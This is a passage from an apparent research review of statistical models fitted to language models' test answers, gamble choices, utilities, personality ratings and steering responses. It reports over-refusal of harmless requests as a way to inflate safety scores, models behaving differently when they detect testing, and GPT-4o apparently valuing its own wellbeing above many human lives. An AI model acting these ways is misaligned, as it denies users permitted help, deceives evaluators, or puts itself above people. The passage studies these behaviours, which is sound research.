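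Some conclusions do not depend on the unit. Ho and colleagues estimate how much less training compute a given capability requires each year by dividing one quantity in capability units by another, so the unit cancels. Their central estimate, a sixfold reduction per year, is still uncertain because they have only three families of language models from which to estimate how capability rises with compute. The three families give estimates of about fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold.

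Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether their method could detect a sudden doubling in the rate of progress. With moderate noise, it usually did so within two or three months. But in simulations with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. At the average rate, if an acceleration had a 50% chance beforehand, a reported acceleration would have at most a 72% chance of being real. In the real data, the rate of progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024, a factor of 1.95, just below their threshold of 2.

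These simulations are a best case because they generate scores from the formula that the method then fits, and they assign benchmarks to language models at random. Real coverage is not random, and the newest benchmarks have mostly low scores. Ho and colleagues think this leads the method to overestimate the difficulty of those benchmarks.

### Is one ability enough?

A single score per language model cannot show that two models are each better at different tasks. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves working out where a photograph was taken, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the photograph benchmark. In another analysis of nearly the same data, which they cite, a second dimension called "Claudiness" accounts for much of the remaining variation. Models that score high on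 it are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

Safety benchmarks are even further from measuring a single dimension. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated the ability of 134 language models on each of their eight benchmarks. They then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that could produce the observed correlations. One factor fit poorly and accounted for only 47% of the variation. Three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, fit well and accounted for 77%.

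The first factor shows why a single safety score would be misleading. Language models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and scores on the two kinds of benchmark had correlations of about −0.7. A developer could therefore raise a language model's score on a benchmark of harmful requests just by making it refuse more of everything.

The other two factors are less certain, because each depends mainly on two benchmarks. The two benchmarks behind "contextual harm" are also the only ones in the set that score answers by searching for particular strings, so this factor may partly reflect the scoring method. One common method for choosing the number of factors supported three, but a variant of it supported only two.

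Even a benchmark on one topic may require more than one ability. In Takayama and Shimizu's analysis of MMLU, the largest component accounted for 64% of the variation in high school psychology and was about 13 times as large as the next. In abstract algebra, it accounted for 26% and was 1.7 times as large as the next.

Another check is for local independence, which means that among language models of equal ability, success on one question gives no information about success on another. This should hold if one ability explains the answers. Psychometricians test it with the correlations between residuals, the parts of the answers that the fit leaves unexplained. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, found an average correlation near zero on several benchmarks. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, about 1% of question pairs exceeded their threshold of 0.20.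 They conclude that local independence holds reasonably well.

A test that checks pairs of questions one at a time can miss a weak pattern that runs through a whole benchmark. Suppose a second skill helps on half of 500 questions and hurts on the other half, leaving residual correlations of 0.05 between questions in the same half and −0.05 between questions in different halves. The average correlation is close to zero and no pair crosses the threshold, but the second skill accounts for about 5% of the variation left after the model is fitted.

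*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) looked for such broader patterns and found some that a single skill did not fully explain. One pattern grouped language models by family, and among 276 pairs of models, a Phi pair and a Llama pair had the most similar residuals. Part of the extra structure came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which chose the letter A in an estimated 90% of its guesses. A second dimension can therefore be an answering habit rather than a skill. *AI Cartography* (2026) proves that an unmodelled habit of this kind generally leaves correlated residuals on the questions it affects, and that a standard test will detect them if there are enough test takers.

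These checks need results on individual questions, which is one reason *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing them. Ho and colleagues used average scores because many benchmarks release nothing else. They acknowledge that with average scores, splitting a benchmark into two halves and reporting them separately would make it count roughly twice in the fit, although the answers would be the same.

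### How leaked questions and new test takers change the parameters

When test questions leak into training data, their fitted difficulty and discrimination change. Suppose a question has a difficulty of 2 and a discrimination of 1, and half the language models at every ability level then memorize the answer. The success rate rises from 12% to 56% at an ability of 0, and from 50% to 75% at an ability of 2. A two-parameter curve through these two new rates has a difficulty of about −0.6 and a discrimination of 0.43. The question looks easier and less informative, although it is as hard as before for models that have not memorized the answer.

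If only one language model has memorized some answers, its ability estimate rises instead. It may also show an odd pattern, answering hard questions correctly and easy ones incorrectly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a statistic that detects such patterns to look for language models that change their behavior when they are being tested. They told language models to be extremely cautious on only some questions, and the statistic detected at least 80% of these cases while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary language models.

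Ho and colleagues looked for signs that developers tune their language models to well-known benchmarks. They estimated models' capabilities separately from benchmarks that major developers report and from benchmarks that they do not. The estimates from reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, about a fifth of a year's progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences of similar size, so the result is compatible with either no tuning or a modest amount.

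Many studies set the average ability of the tested language models to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, so a language model's score depends on which others are tested. A language model that scores 1 among those of one year would score −1 among later ones that are two standard deviations better on average. Anchoring the scale to fixed questions prevents this, as long as the questions are equally hard for old and new language models. If the anchor questions leaked into training data, newer language models would look more able than they are. Ho and colleagues found that their estimates changed little when they used other benchmarks as the anchor.

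The distribution of abilities also matters, because common fitting methods assume it is normal. Language models may instead form clusters, with many small open models and a few very strong ones. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four fitting methods in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six benchmarks. Classical methods could become too slow for large benchmarks, while faster methods could give unreliable rankings and question parameters when there were few language models or their abilities were not normally distributed. *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?* (Lee, 2026) refitted 504 datasets from 273 studies without assuming normality. The reliability of the scores usually changed little when the question parameters stayed fixed, but it changed more in some datasets when Lee refitted those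 parameters too.

The scoring procedure can also change a language model's estimated ability. Takayama and Shimizu had data from both leaderboards for 22 language models. One leaderboard recorded the probability of the correct option, and the other recorded whether the generated answer was right. Ability estimates tended to be higher when they were based on generated answers. Most of the difference in average scores disappeared when the researchers counted an answer as correct whenever the right option had the highest probability. An ability score therefore describes a language model under a particular prompt and scoring rule.

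### Shorter tests that predict the full score

Item response models have a strong record at a more modest task, predicting how a language model would score on a full benchmark from its answers to a few questions. The reason they can do this is clear from the formula for the information that a question provides:

$$I = a^2 P(1 - P)$$

If two questions have the same discrimination, one that a language model has a 50% chance of solving provides about five times as much information about the model's ability as one it has a 95% chance of solving. An adaptive test estimates ability after each answer and then picks the most informative remaining question.

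Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on language models not used to calibrate the questions. On several safety benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen questions were enough to recover the full score, which reduced the amount of testing by 97% to 99%. Fixed 25-question tests, with one test for each of their three factors, used less than 2% of all the questions. The chosen questions predicted full scores better than random sets of the same size. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied a neural version of the method to 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks. The smaller benchmarks they built from it agreed more closely with human preferences.

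These results justify using ability scores to save money on testing. This use does not require the ability to be a single skill, because a short test can predict a full score even if that score mixes several skills or is inflated by leaked questions. Predicting scores for new language models was also easier than it looks, because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues divided their language models at random, so members of the same family could appear in both the calibration and the test groups. Leaving every member of a family out of calibration would show whether the short tests also work for a language model from a new family.

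## Do fitted preferences and personality scores describe a stable disposition?

Researchers also fit choice models to the choices language models make. A choice model gives each option a utility, a number for how strongly the language model favors it. People then read these utilities as facts about the language model's character, such as that it avoids risk or values some lives above others. That reading is justified only if the utilities stay much the same when someone asks the question differently.

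### Utilities and noise

A simple choice model turns the difference between two utilities into a probability:

$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(u_A - u_B)}}$$

Here β measures decisiveness. When β is zero, the language model is equally likely to choose either option, and when β is very large, it almost always chooses the one with the higher utility. If options A and B have utilities of 3 and 1 and β is 0.5, the model picks A 73% of the time. The probability is the same if the utilities are 6 and 2 and β is 0.25. Like ability scores, utilities have no natural unit, so the researcher must choose one, often by setting β to 1.

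How we interpret a change in choices depends on whether we fix β or the utilities by convention. Suppose further training raises the share of A choices from 73% to 88%, which doubles the log odds. A fit with β fixed gives a preference twice as strong, while a fit with the utilities fixed gives the same preference with half the noise. We cannot tell from the choices which description is right.

When a language model answers with a single letter, researchers can change β by a known amount, which they can't do with people. Halving the sampling temperature (the setting for how random the output is) exactly doubles the log-odds between the letters. Researchers can then check that the ratios between utility gaps stay the same.

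### Prospect theory's parameters

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people choose between gambles. A common version has two functions:

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\alpha} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases} \qquad\quad w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

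The utility of a chance *p* of winning or losing *x* is *w*(*p*)*v*(*x*). If α is below 1, each extra dollar adds less value than the one before, which makes a person cautious about gains. Loss aversion is measured by λ, and when λ is 2, a loss weighs twice as much as an equal gain. The parameter γ sets how probabilities are distorted. When γ is 0.7, a 10% chance counts as 17% and a 90% chance as 78%.

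Different combinations of these parameters can explain the same choice. Someone who is indifferent between 42 dollars for certain and a coin flip for 100 dollars might have an α of 0.80 and not distort probabilities. The same person might instead value money linearly (α = 1) and distort probabilities with a γ of 0.61. A gamble with different odds can distinguish these explanations, because a 10% chance of 100 dollars is worth about 6 dollars in the first case and 19 in the second.

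A change in the curvature α can also be partly offset by a change in β, which controls how noisy choices are. Raising α from 0.7 to 0.8 raises the value of 100 dollars from 25 to 40, so β has to fall by more than a third to keep choices about equally variable. If a gamble involves only losses, λ multiplies every value, so β and λ affect choices only through their product.

Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne (2022), in *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition*, studied this problem in models of people. They argue that parameters are especially likely to be strongly correlated when a model combines a subjective value function with a probabilistic choice rule. They found such correlations in prospect theory and in well-known models of categorization and memory. In their simulations, the correlations made it harder to detect differences between groups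 and links between a parameter and other measurements. In simulations of a simpler gambling model with a true curvature of 0.3, the average estimate was 0.30 when choices were fairly consistent but 0.59 when they were noisier.

Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues found that modeling error differently reduces the problem. A model can use a constant error term, which is a fixed chance of picking the worse option however large the difference in utility, or it can let the parameters themselves vary from choice to choice. In both cases only the sign of the utility difference matters, so rescaling the utilities no longer changes the predictions. However, a constant error term can't capture the fact that close decisions are noisier than easy ones.

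### Prospect theory fitted to language models

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, gave seven language models 35 pairs of lotteries from an established experiment on people and sampled each choice 256 times. Fitted loss aversion ranged from 0.01 for two small models to exactly 4.000 for GPT-5-Mini. Both values look like limits of the parameter search. They counted a fit as reliable if its average error in choice rates was at most 0.20 and it improved enough on random guessing. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B failed. Qwen2.5-7B passed with a loss aversion of 0.01 and a γ of 3.6, so meeting these criteria does not guarantee sensible parameters.

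Wang and colleagues' choice rule has no β, which amounts to fixing it at 1, so differences in noise affect the fitted α. For example, a language model might value money in proportion to its amount but choose erratically, picking a coin flip for 100 dollars over a certain 40 dollars 69% of the time. Under this rule, an α of 1 would predict that the model picks the coin flip almost always. Matching the 69% requires lowering α to about 0.8, which makes the noise look like risk aversion. Most of the reliable fits had an α between 0.4 and 0.6, which Wang and colleagues interpret as consistent risk aversion. Refitting with β free would show how much of this apparent risk aversion is noise.

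They also tested a change of wording by estimating what probability each language model attached to phrases such as "highly likely", then replacing the numerical probabilities in the lotteries with these phrases. For most models α changed little, but λ and γ shifted more, and some estimates for small models reached the limits of their allowed range. The phrases matched the original probabilities only approximately, which could explain part of the shift. Even so, a loss-aversion value estimated under one wording is a poor guide to choices under another.

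*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) found that prospect theory fitted best for eight of nine language models and predicted 73% to 95% of choices. The study describes loss aversion as weak and inconsistent, with values from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with about 2 in people.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, ran the broadest test of stability, with 20 language models and 360 people. They used three pairs of gambles and varied the order of the options, whether the outcomes were gains or losses, whether the prompt asked for an explanation, and whether the gambles were shown as stated odds or as a list of past payoffs. Each language model answered 324 questions ten times, always at a temperature of 1.

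Ge and colleagues fitted two versions of prospect theory, a standard one with λ and a single β, and another with separate βs for gains and losses. Both fitted about equally well. But for people choosing from stated odds, the risk parameter was 0.04 (extreme caution) in the first version and 0.87 (close to neutral) in the second. Ge and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of separating λ from β in gambles with only losses.

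On held-out data, the second version's predictions correlated at 0.96 to 1.00 with the actual choice rates of three leading reasoning models, and at 0.55 to 0.87 with those of conversational models. These correlations are less impressive than they look, because the formula ignores order and explanations and so makes only six different predictions from stated odds, with four parameters to fit them. The next table shows the ratio of the first option's utility to the second's under two of the published fits.

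| Gains | Expected value | GPT-5.1 (α = 0.87, γ = 0.81) | Olmo-3-7B-Think (α = 1.33, γ = 1.16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100, or 34% chance of 96 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 80% chance of 5,000, or 3,500 for certain | 1.14 | 1.005 | 1.32 |
| 10% chance of 7, or 20% chance of 4 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Both sets of fitted parameters favor the same option in every row, as does expected value, and all three switch to the other option for losses. A language model that nearly always picks the option with the higher expected value will therefore fit either set, even though the parameters, taken literally, make GPT-5.1 averse to risk and Olmo fond of it. The held-out correlation was 1.00 for both models, but this accuracy does not show their attitudes to risk. Ge and colleagues advise against treating the fitted values as precise estimates.

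Their qualitative finding is much more robust. The leading reasoning models usually chose the higher expected payoff, regardless of the order, the framing or whether they were asked for an explanation. The difference between reasoning and conversational models also held across three ways of opening the prompt. This is good evidence of a stable disposition in these tasks, although it may reflect skill at arithmetic more than a preference for money. For conversational models, the parameters mostly reflect the format of the task. GPT-4.1 chose almost at random among losses (β = 0.01) but very consistently among gains (β = 205) with stated odds. With lists of payoffs, the pattern reversed, with a β of 39 for losses and 0.01 for gains.

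*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) compared worded scenarios with a purely mathematical version of the same decision and found that the wording affected five language models' risk preferences.

Most real decisions come without stated odds, so choices depend on beliefs about the odds as well as on utilities. Suppose a language model is indifferent between treating a patient and not treating them. If it puts the chance of disease at 10%, its indifference implies that missing the disease is nine times as bad as treating a healthy person. If it puts the chance at 30%, the ratio is only 2.3. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues therefore ask the model for its probabilities separately before fitting its utilities. The method works if the probabilities the model states are the ones that guide its choices.

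### Utilities for lives and other outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted utilities to a far wider range of outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a kayak or an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. They put each question 20 times, ten in each order. Their choice model gives every outcome an average utility μ and a variance *s*², and the chance of preferring *x* to *y* is

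$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{s_x^2 + s_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Mazeika and colleagues report in the conference version of their paper that the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's held-out comparisons, against 50.3% for simulated random answers. The largest language models also rarely preferred *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* but *z* to *x*. These results are strong evidence that the answers follow a consistent order. But the held-out comparisons used the same outcomes and the same question as the comparisons used for fitting, so they resemble random cross-validation and cannot show that the order holds for other outcomes or questions.

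To test that separately, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, changed the punctuation, phrasing and option labels, and placed the questions inside long programming tasks. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini remained highly correlated throughout. Across temperatures the correlation exceeded 0.99, although correlation doesn't measure changes in the scale of the utilities. These results support a stable ranking of very different outcomes, at least for the default assistant. When a language model answered as Bernie Sanders and as Donald Trump, the two sets of utilities correlated at only 0.13.

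The paper's most widely discussed numbers are exchange rates between lives. To obtain them, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of saving *N* people from a group as *a* ln *N* + *b*. They concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and ten Christian lives for one atheist's. If two groups have the same *a*, the exchange rate is

$$\frac{N_1}{N_2} = e^{(b_2 - b_1)/a}$$

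This ratio does not depend on the unit of utility, which is an advantage. But it is extremely sensitive to shifts in utility when *a* is small, that is, when the answers respond only weakly to the number of people. With an *a* of 0.2, a shift of 0.3 in one group's utility changes the exchange rate 4.5-fold. If the utilities have a standard deviation of 1, individual outcomes can shift by that much between two wordings even when the correlation between the wordings is 0.92.

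A critic reran the experiment with the released code and a clearer question. The original question asked which of two groups being saved would be better news, without stating that the other group would die. The new version stated who would live and who would die under each option. The number of Christian lives per atheist life fell from 5.9 to 1.4, and American lives per Japanese life from 6.2 to 1.7. The formula above would give the first change if GPT-4o became five times as sensitive to numbers, or a fifth as sensitive to religion. The order of the groups stayed the same.

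The paper's first author replied that the question was meant to compare two pieces of news, and that a version that spells out the deaths describes different states of the world. He agreed that the language models have no single utility function and said that letting them reason first brought the exchange rates much closer to one. This is a reasonable defense of using the utilities to summarize the answers. It also means that "ten lives for one" describes answers to a particular question, so the number should not be used to predict what GPT-4o would do in an emergency.

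The critic raised a similar doubt about the finding that GPT-4o values its own wellbeing above that of many people. In a smaller test, GPT-4o-mini valued healthy years for "you" far more than healthy years for "you (an AI assistant…)", so it may have been answering as if "you" were a human.

When their preference is weak, some language models always pick A, or always B, regardless of which outcome the letter stands for. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference, and point out that averaging over both orders makes the utilities predict held-out choices better. But a bias toward one letter would produce the same improvement, so the improvement does not distinguish between the two explanations.

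Averaging over the two option orders can hide a real preference. Suppose that a language model's preference for *x* adds 1 to the log-odds of picking *x*, and a bias toward the letter A adds 3 to the log-odds of picking option A. The model picks *x* 98% of the time when *x* is option A and 12% of the time when it is option B. The average is 55%, which looks like near-indifference. Without the bias, the model would pick *x* 73% of the time. Adding a parameter for position to the choice model would recover the preference.

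The same approach can test for a disposition directly. A researcher could fit one set of utilities to choices made under several wordings, allow each wording its own noise and position bias, and use the utilities to predict choices under a new wording. If utilities fitted to the new wording alone predict those choices much better, the shared utilities do not describe a stable preference.

### Personality questionnaires

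Personality questionnaires collect ratings instead of choices. People rate how well statements such as "I enjoy parties" describe them, and the ratings for related statements add up to a trait score. The best-known questionnaires measure the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The case for five traits rests largely on factor structure. People who agree with one statement about extraversion tend to agree with the others, and factor analysis of many people's answers yields roughly five such groups of statements.

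A factor model describes the rating of statement *i* as

$$x_i = \tau_i + \ell_i\,\eta + e_i$$

where η is the trait, ℓᵢ the loading (how strongly the rating depends on the trait), τᵢ the baseline and *e*ᵢ everything else. Measurement invariance means that the statements relate to the trait in the same way in two groups. Researchers usually test it in steps, asking whether the same statements belong to the same traits, then whether the loadings are equal, then whether the baselines are. Comparing the groups' average scores requires all three.

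Language models could easily fail the last step. Suppose two of the ten statements on a neuroticism scale concern sleep and fatigue, and a language model rates both two points lower than a person with the same level of neuroticism would, because it has no body. This lowers its average score by 0.4 points on a five-point scale, so it wrongly appears calmer than the person.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found that language models often agreed with both a statement and its opposite, for example that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. When the models were prompted to play different characters, their answers did not separate into the five factors found in people. A tendency to agree with everything can produce such a pattern. On a scale with equal numbers of opposite statements, it also leads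 to a middling score, which a reader could mistake for a moderate personality.

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They gave two Big Five questionnaires to Google's PaLM models, with many short biographies in the prompts. For larger models trained to follow instructions, ratings within each trait were consistent, and scores from the two questionnaires agreed. These checks show that the scores are reliable and that two tests of a trait measure something in common. A model can pass them even if its answers lack the five-factor structure or have a different baseline from people's, so the two studies can both be right.

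In both studies, much of the variation between "test takers" came from characters that the researchers had put in the prompt. Consistent scores therefore show that a language model can play a described person coherently, but they are weak evidence about how it behaves when nobody assigns it a character.

*How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) examines whether personality and risk-taking are related in language models as they are in people, and cites earlier work in which describing a character to a model changed how much risk it took. But *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) found that assigning a gender or an age may not change the fitted risk and loss-aversion parameters, although both are linked to risk-taking in people. To attribute a trait to the default assistant, a researcher would have to test it without assigning a character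 and show that the trait's score stays the same when the questionnaire's statements are reworded, reversed and reordered.

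## Does the parameter agree with evidence that was not used to fit it?

A personality score that changes little when the questions are reworded is a stable summary of a language model's answers. Calling it a trait of the model is the strongest of the four claims in the first section, so it must be supported by either an intervention that changes only the matching parameter or a separate measurement of the same quantity.

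### Changing one parameter at a time

Psychologists call the first requirement selective influence, and they have often tested it on the diffusion model of quick choices. Telling people to hurry should lower the threshold, and making the task harder should lower the drift rate. Neither change should affect the model's third main parameter, the non-decision time, which is the time spent on things like seeing the stimulus and pressing the key.

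Dutilh and colleagues, in *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference*, ran a blinded test. They made 14 datasets, each with two conditions that could differ in ease, caution or bias, and 17 teams of experts tried to infer the differences from people's responses. According to Smith and Lilburn (2020), in *Vision for the blind*, the teams generally recovered the parameters well, but all three kinds of manipulation also changed the estimated non-decision time. *Empirical validation of the diffusion model for recognition memory* reports the same pattern in three experiments, where each manipulation had a large effect on its target parameter but also affected others.

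A side effect does not always count against the parameter. People who are told to hurry may also look less carefully, which should lower the drift rate. *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model* lists several studies in which the drift rate fell. The test therefore depends on how precise the intervention is. Researchers can intervene inside a language model, which is more precise than using a prompt that prescribes one method of addition.

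### Examples and steering

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, used activation steering, which adds a vector to a language model's internal activations while it reads the prompt. To build the vector, they averaged the activations for answers that fit a character, such as a psychopath, and subtracted the average for answers that do not. They propose that steering changes the model's prior belief that it should play the character, while examples in the prompt add evidence:

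$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here *p* is the probability of the answer that fits the character, *m* is the steering strength, and *N* is the number of examples. *b* is the prior log-odds, *a* is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ and α set how quickly evidence builds up. The formula is related to the Bayesian in-context law, with its plateaus fixed at 0 and 1.

Suppose *b* is −4, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. Without steering, the fitting answer becomes more likely than not after 16 examples, because √16 = 4. Steering that adds 1 to the log-odds lowers this to 9 examples, and steering that subtracts 1 raises it to 25.

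Bigelow and colleagues tested five characters, each with 1,000 statements that the language model had to accept or reject as its own. They averaged the answers over 100 random prompts for each combination of 25 example counts, from 0 to 128, and 29 steering strengths. They then fitted the four parameters to the resulting 725 averages for each character and language model.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with held-out averages and 0.97 with the observed numbers of examples at which the fitting answer takes over. Results were similar for three other language models, although the second correlation was 0.91 for one. For traits that the language model already tended to show, such as an interest in science, the held-out correlation was 0.87.

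Each fit held out all the data at some steering strengths, usually three neighboring ones. Between −1 and 1 the strengths were 0.1 apart, so a held-out strength there was never more than 0.2 from one in the fit. Every fit also included prompts with each of the 25 example counts. The test therefore shows that the effect of steering is smooth, but not that a fit to short prompts can predict behavior after long ones.

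A correlation is also a weak test of selective influence. For example, the invented parameters above could be used with 0, 4, 16, 36, 64 and 100 examples and steering that adds −2, 0 or 2. If steering also made every example count for 15% less or 15% more, the additive formula, which ignores this, would still have a correlation of about 0.985 with the true probabilities, even though it would be wrong by 21 percentage points in one case. A better test would be to fit γ and α separately at each steering strength and check whether they stay the same.

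### Would another additive account fit as well?

Another additive account would fit exactly as well if it led to the same formula. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) reaches a similar result without mentioning beliefs. In its simplified transformer, steering adds a fixed amount per unit of strength to each token's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability). The log-odds between two tokens then change linearly with strength, and the probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve.

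Their theory does not apply directly to the characters, because it treats a concept as a set of tokens. In Bigelow and colleagues' data, the answer that matched the character was "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so a constant push toward one word would cancel out. But the language model could have an internal score for how strongly to act like the character. If examples and steering both raise that score, the formula follows, whether or not the score works like a belief.

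Additivity supports the formula and makes it less likely that steering greatly changes how the language model uses examples. But calling *b* a "prior" adds little, because *b* is just the log-odds of the fitting answer with no examples and no steering.

The Bayesian account does make predictions that could fail. Every example in the experiments fitted the character, but according to Bigelow and colleagues' derivation, each example that contradicts the character should cancel one that fits. A prompt with 48 fitting and 16 contradicting examples, in any order, should therefore provide half as much evidence as one with 64 fitting examples. This prediction would fail if the language model mostly followed the last few examples.

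A second test is how far an estimate moves when new evidence arrives. Suppose two people start out considering every possible bias of a coin equally likely. One sees 5 heads and 5 tails, the other sees 50 of each, and both then expect heads half the time. Ten more heads should raise the first person's estimate to 73% but the second's only to 54%. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) measures this resistance to new evidence in language models separately from their current answer. It also points out that Bigelow and colleagues apply steering the whole time the language model processes the evidence, and that their formula does not cover a single change to the activations.

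Other results suggest that steering does not always change only what it is meant to change. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a language model toward sadness also changed its belief in anger. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) tested a vector built to favor correct answers in Gemma 3 4B. The vector favored whichever answer was already more probable, even when that answer was wrong. A constant shift toward correct answers cannot produce this pattern, which is closer to a rise in decisiveness, the β of the choice models in the last section. Bigelow and colleagues' interpretation may still hold for the characters they studied, but these experiments, which used different tasks, limit how far it generalizes.

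The reading also doesn't fit Bigelow and colleagues' own results for very strong steering. Such steering drove the answers toward 50%, even after many examples, whereas an extreme prior should make the language model certain. They therefore restrict the formula to moderate steering strengths.

### Three parameters for small transformers

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) fit less of their formula to data in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They trained small transformers on a known number of tasks, from 4 to 4,096. In one setting, each task is an urn with its own mix of balls, and the transformer predicts the next ball from a series of draws.

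There are two ideal strategies. A memorizing predictor works out which of the training urns the balls probably came from. A generalizing predictor estimates the mix from the draws alone, as if any mix were possible. Wurgaft and colleagues describe the transformer's output as a weighted average of the two, and the log-odds of the memorizing weight are

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \ln 2\,\left(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\right)$$

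Here *N* is the number of training steps, Δ*L* is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is, and *K*_M and *K*_G are the complexities of the memorizing and generalizing predictors. Early in training, the second term favors the simpler predictor, which is usually the generalizing one. The first term grows with training and eventually favors the memorizing one.

They fitted only α, β and γ, using 80% of the combinations of training time and number of tasks. The formula then predicted the transformers' outputs closely, including for the other 20%. In a linear regression setting, for example, the average *R*² was 0.97.

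Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only three parameters. Because the tasks were known, they could calculate both predictors and their losses exactly, and they estimated complexity from the compressed size of each predictor's code and data. This left little room to fit strategies that the transformers were not using. But none of the three parameters has a known true value, so the researchers could not use the tasks to confirm them directly.

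The memorizing weight implied by the formula had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with a measure of how close the transformer's outputs were to each predictor, but this check is not fully independent of the fit. If an output is a mixture of the two predictors with weight *w* on the memorizing one, its Euclidean distance from the generalizing predictor is a fraction *w* of the distance between the two predictors, and its distance from the memorizing predictor is a fraction 1 − *w*. The measure then equals *w* exactly, so a formula that predicts the outputs well must nearly match the measure too.

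The evidence for β is better, because it comes from an intervention. Wurgaft and colleagues interpret β as a penalty on complexity that should be smaller in larger transformers. When they widened one part of the transformers, memorization increased and the fitted β fell. To show selective influence, they would also need α and γ to stay the same.

The size of β means little by itself because the formula has no separate coefficient for complexity. If a predictor compresses to 10,000 bits and β is 0.5, *K*^β is 100. If a worse compressor needs 20,000 bits, β must be 0.465 to give the same result. The complexity estimates also failed in three classification experiments. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the generalizing predictor's size by five to get a good fit, so complexity was partly adjustable in those experiments.

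The derivation takes α from the power law by which loss falls during training, so a researcher could estimate the exponent from the loss curve alone and compare it with the value fitted to the outputs.

The formula also predicted that the time until a transformer switches from generalizing to memorizing grows faster than the number of tasks. The measurements matched this prediction over most of the range, but the last two did not. The formula predicts complete memorization, but some transformers trained with a constant learning rate stopped short of it. Lowering the rate during training could reduce this gap, but the effect depended heavily on the training settings.

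### A scaling exponent predicted from text

The second kind of test compares a parameter with a value from another source. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, do this for the exponent that describes how loss falls as training data grow. Their argument has three steps:

1. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance *n* between them, roughly as *n*^(−β). With *P* training tokens, random noise in the measured link is about *P*^(−1/2). A language model can therefore learn links only up to a distance that grows as *P*^(1/(2β)).
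2. The next token becomes easier to predict as the number of known earlier tokens grows. The remaining uncertainty above its floor falls as *n*^(−γ).
3. If the language model quickly learns to use all the context within its reach, then the loss above the floor falls as *P*^(−γ/(2β)).

They measured β by counting pairs of tokens in the text, then compared the predicted exponent with the loss of small transformers trained on different amounts of that text. The table gives their estimates with standard errors.

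| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent γ/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (simple generated stories) | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

The fitted exponents agreed with these predictions. Their 95% intervals overlapped the predicted range for fits to as many as 10 of the first 12 points on TinyStories, and to all 8 points on WikiText. This agreement is much stronger evidence than a close fit, because the prediction used no parameters fitted to the learning curves.

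However, the measurement of γ is not fully independent. Nobody can count every possible long context, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained language models, using the one trained on the most text. This method is not circular, because γ describes how loss falls as context gets longer, while the scaling exponent describes how it falls as training data increases. Several architectures also gave similar values of γ. But a fault in the training could affect both γ and the measured scaling exponent.

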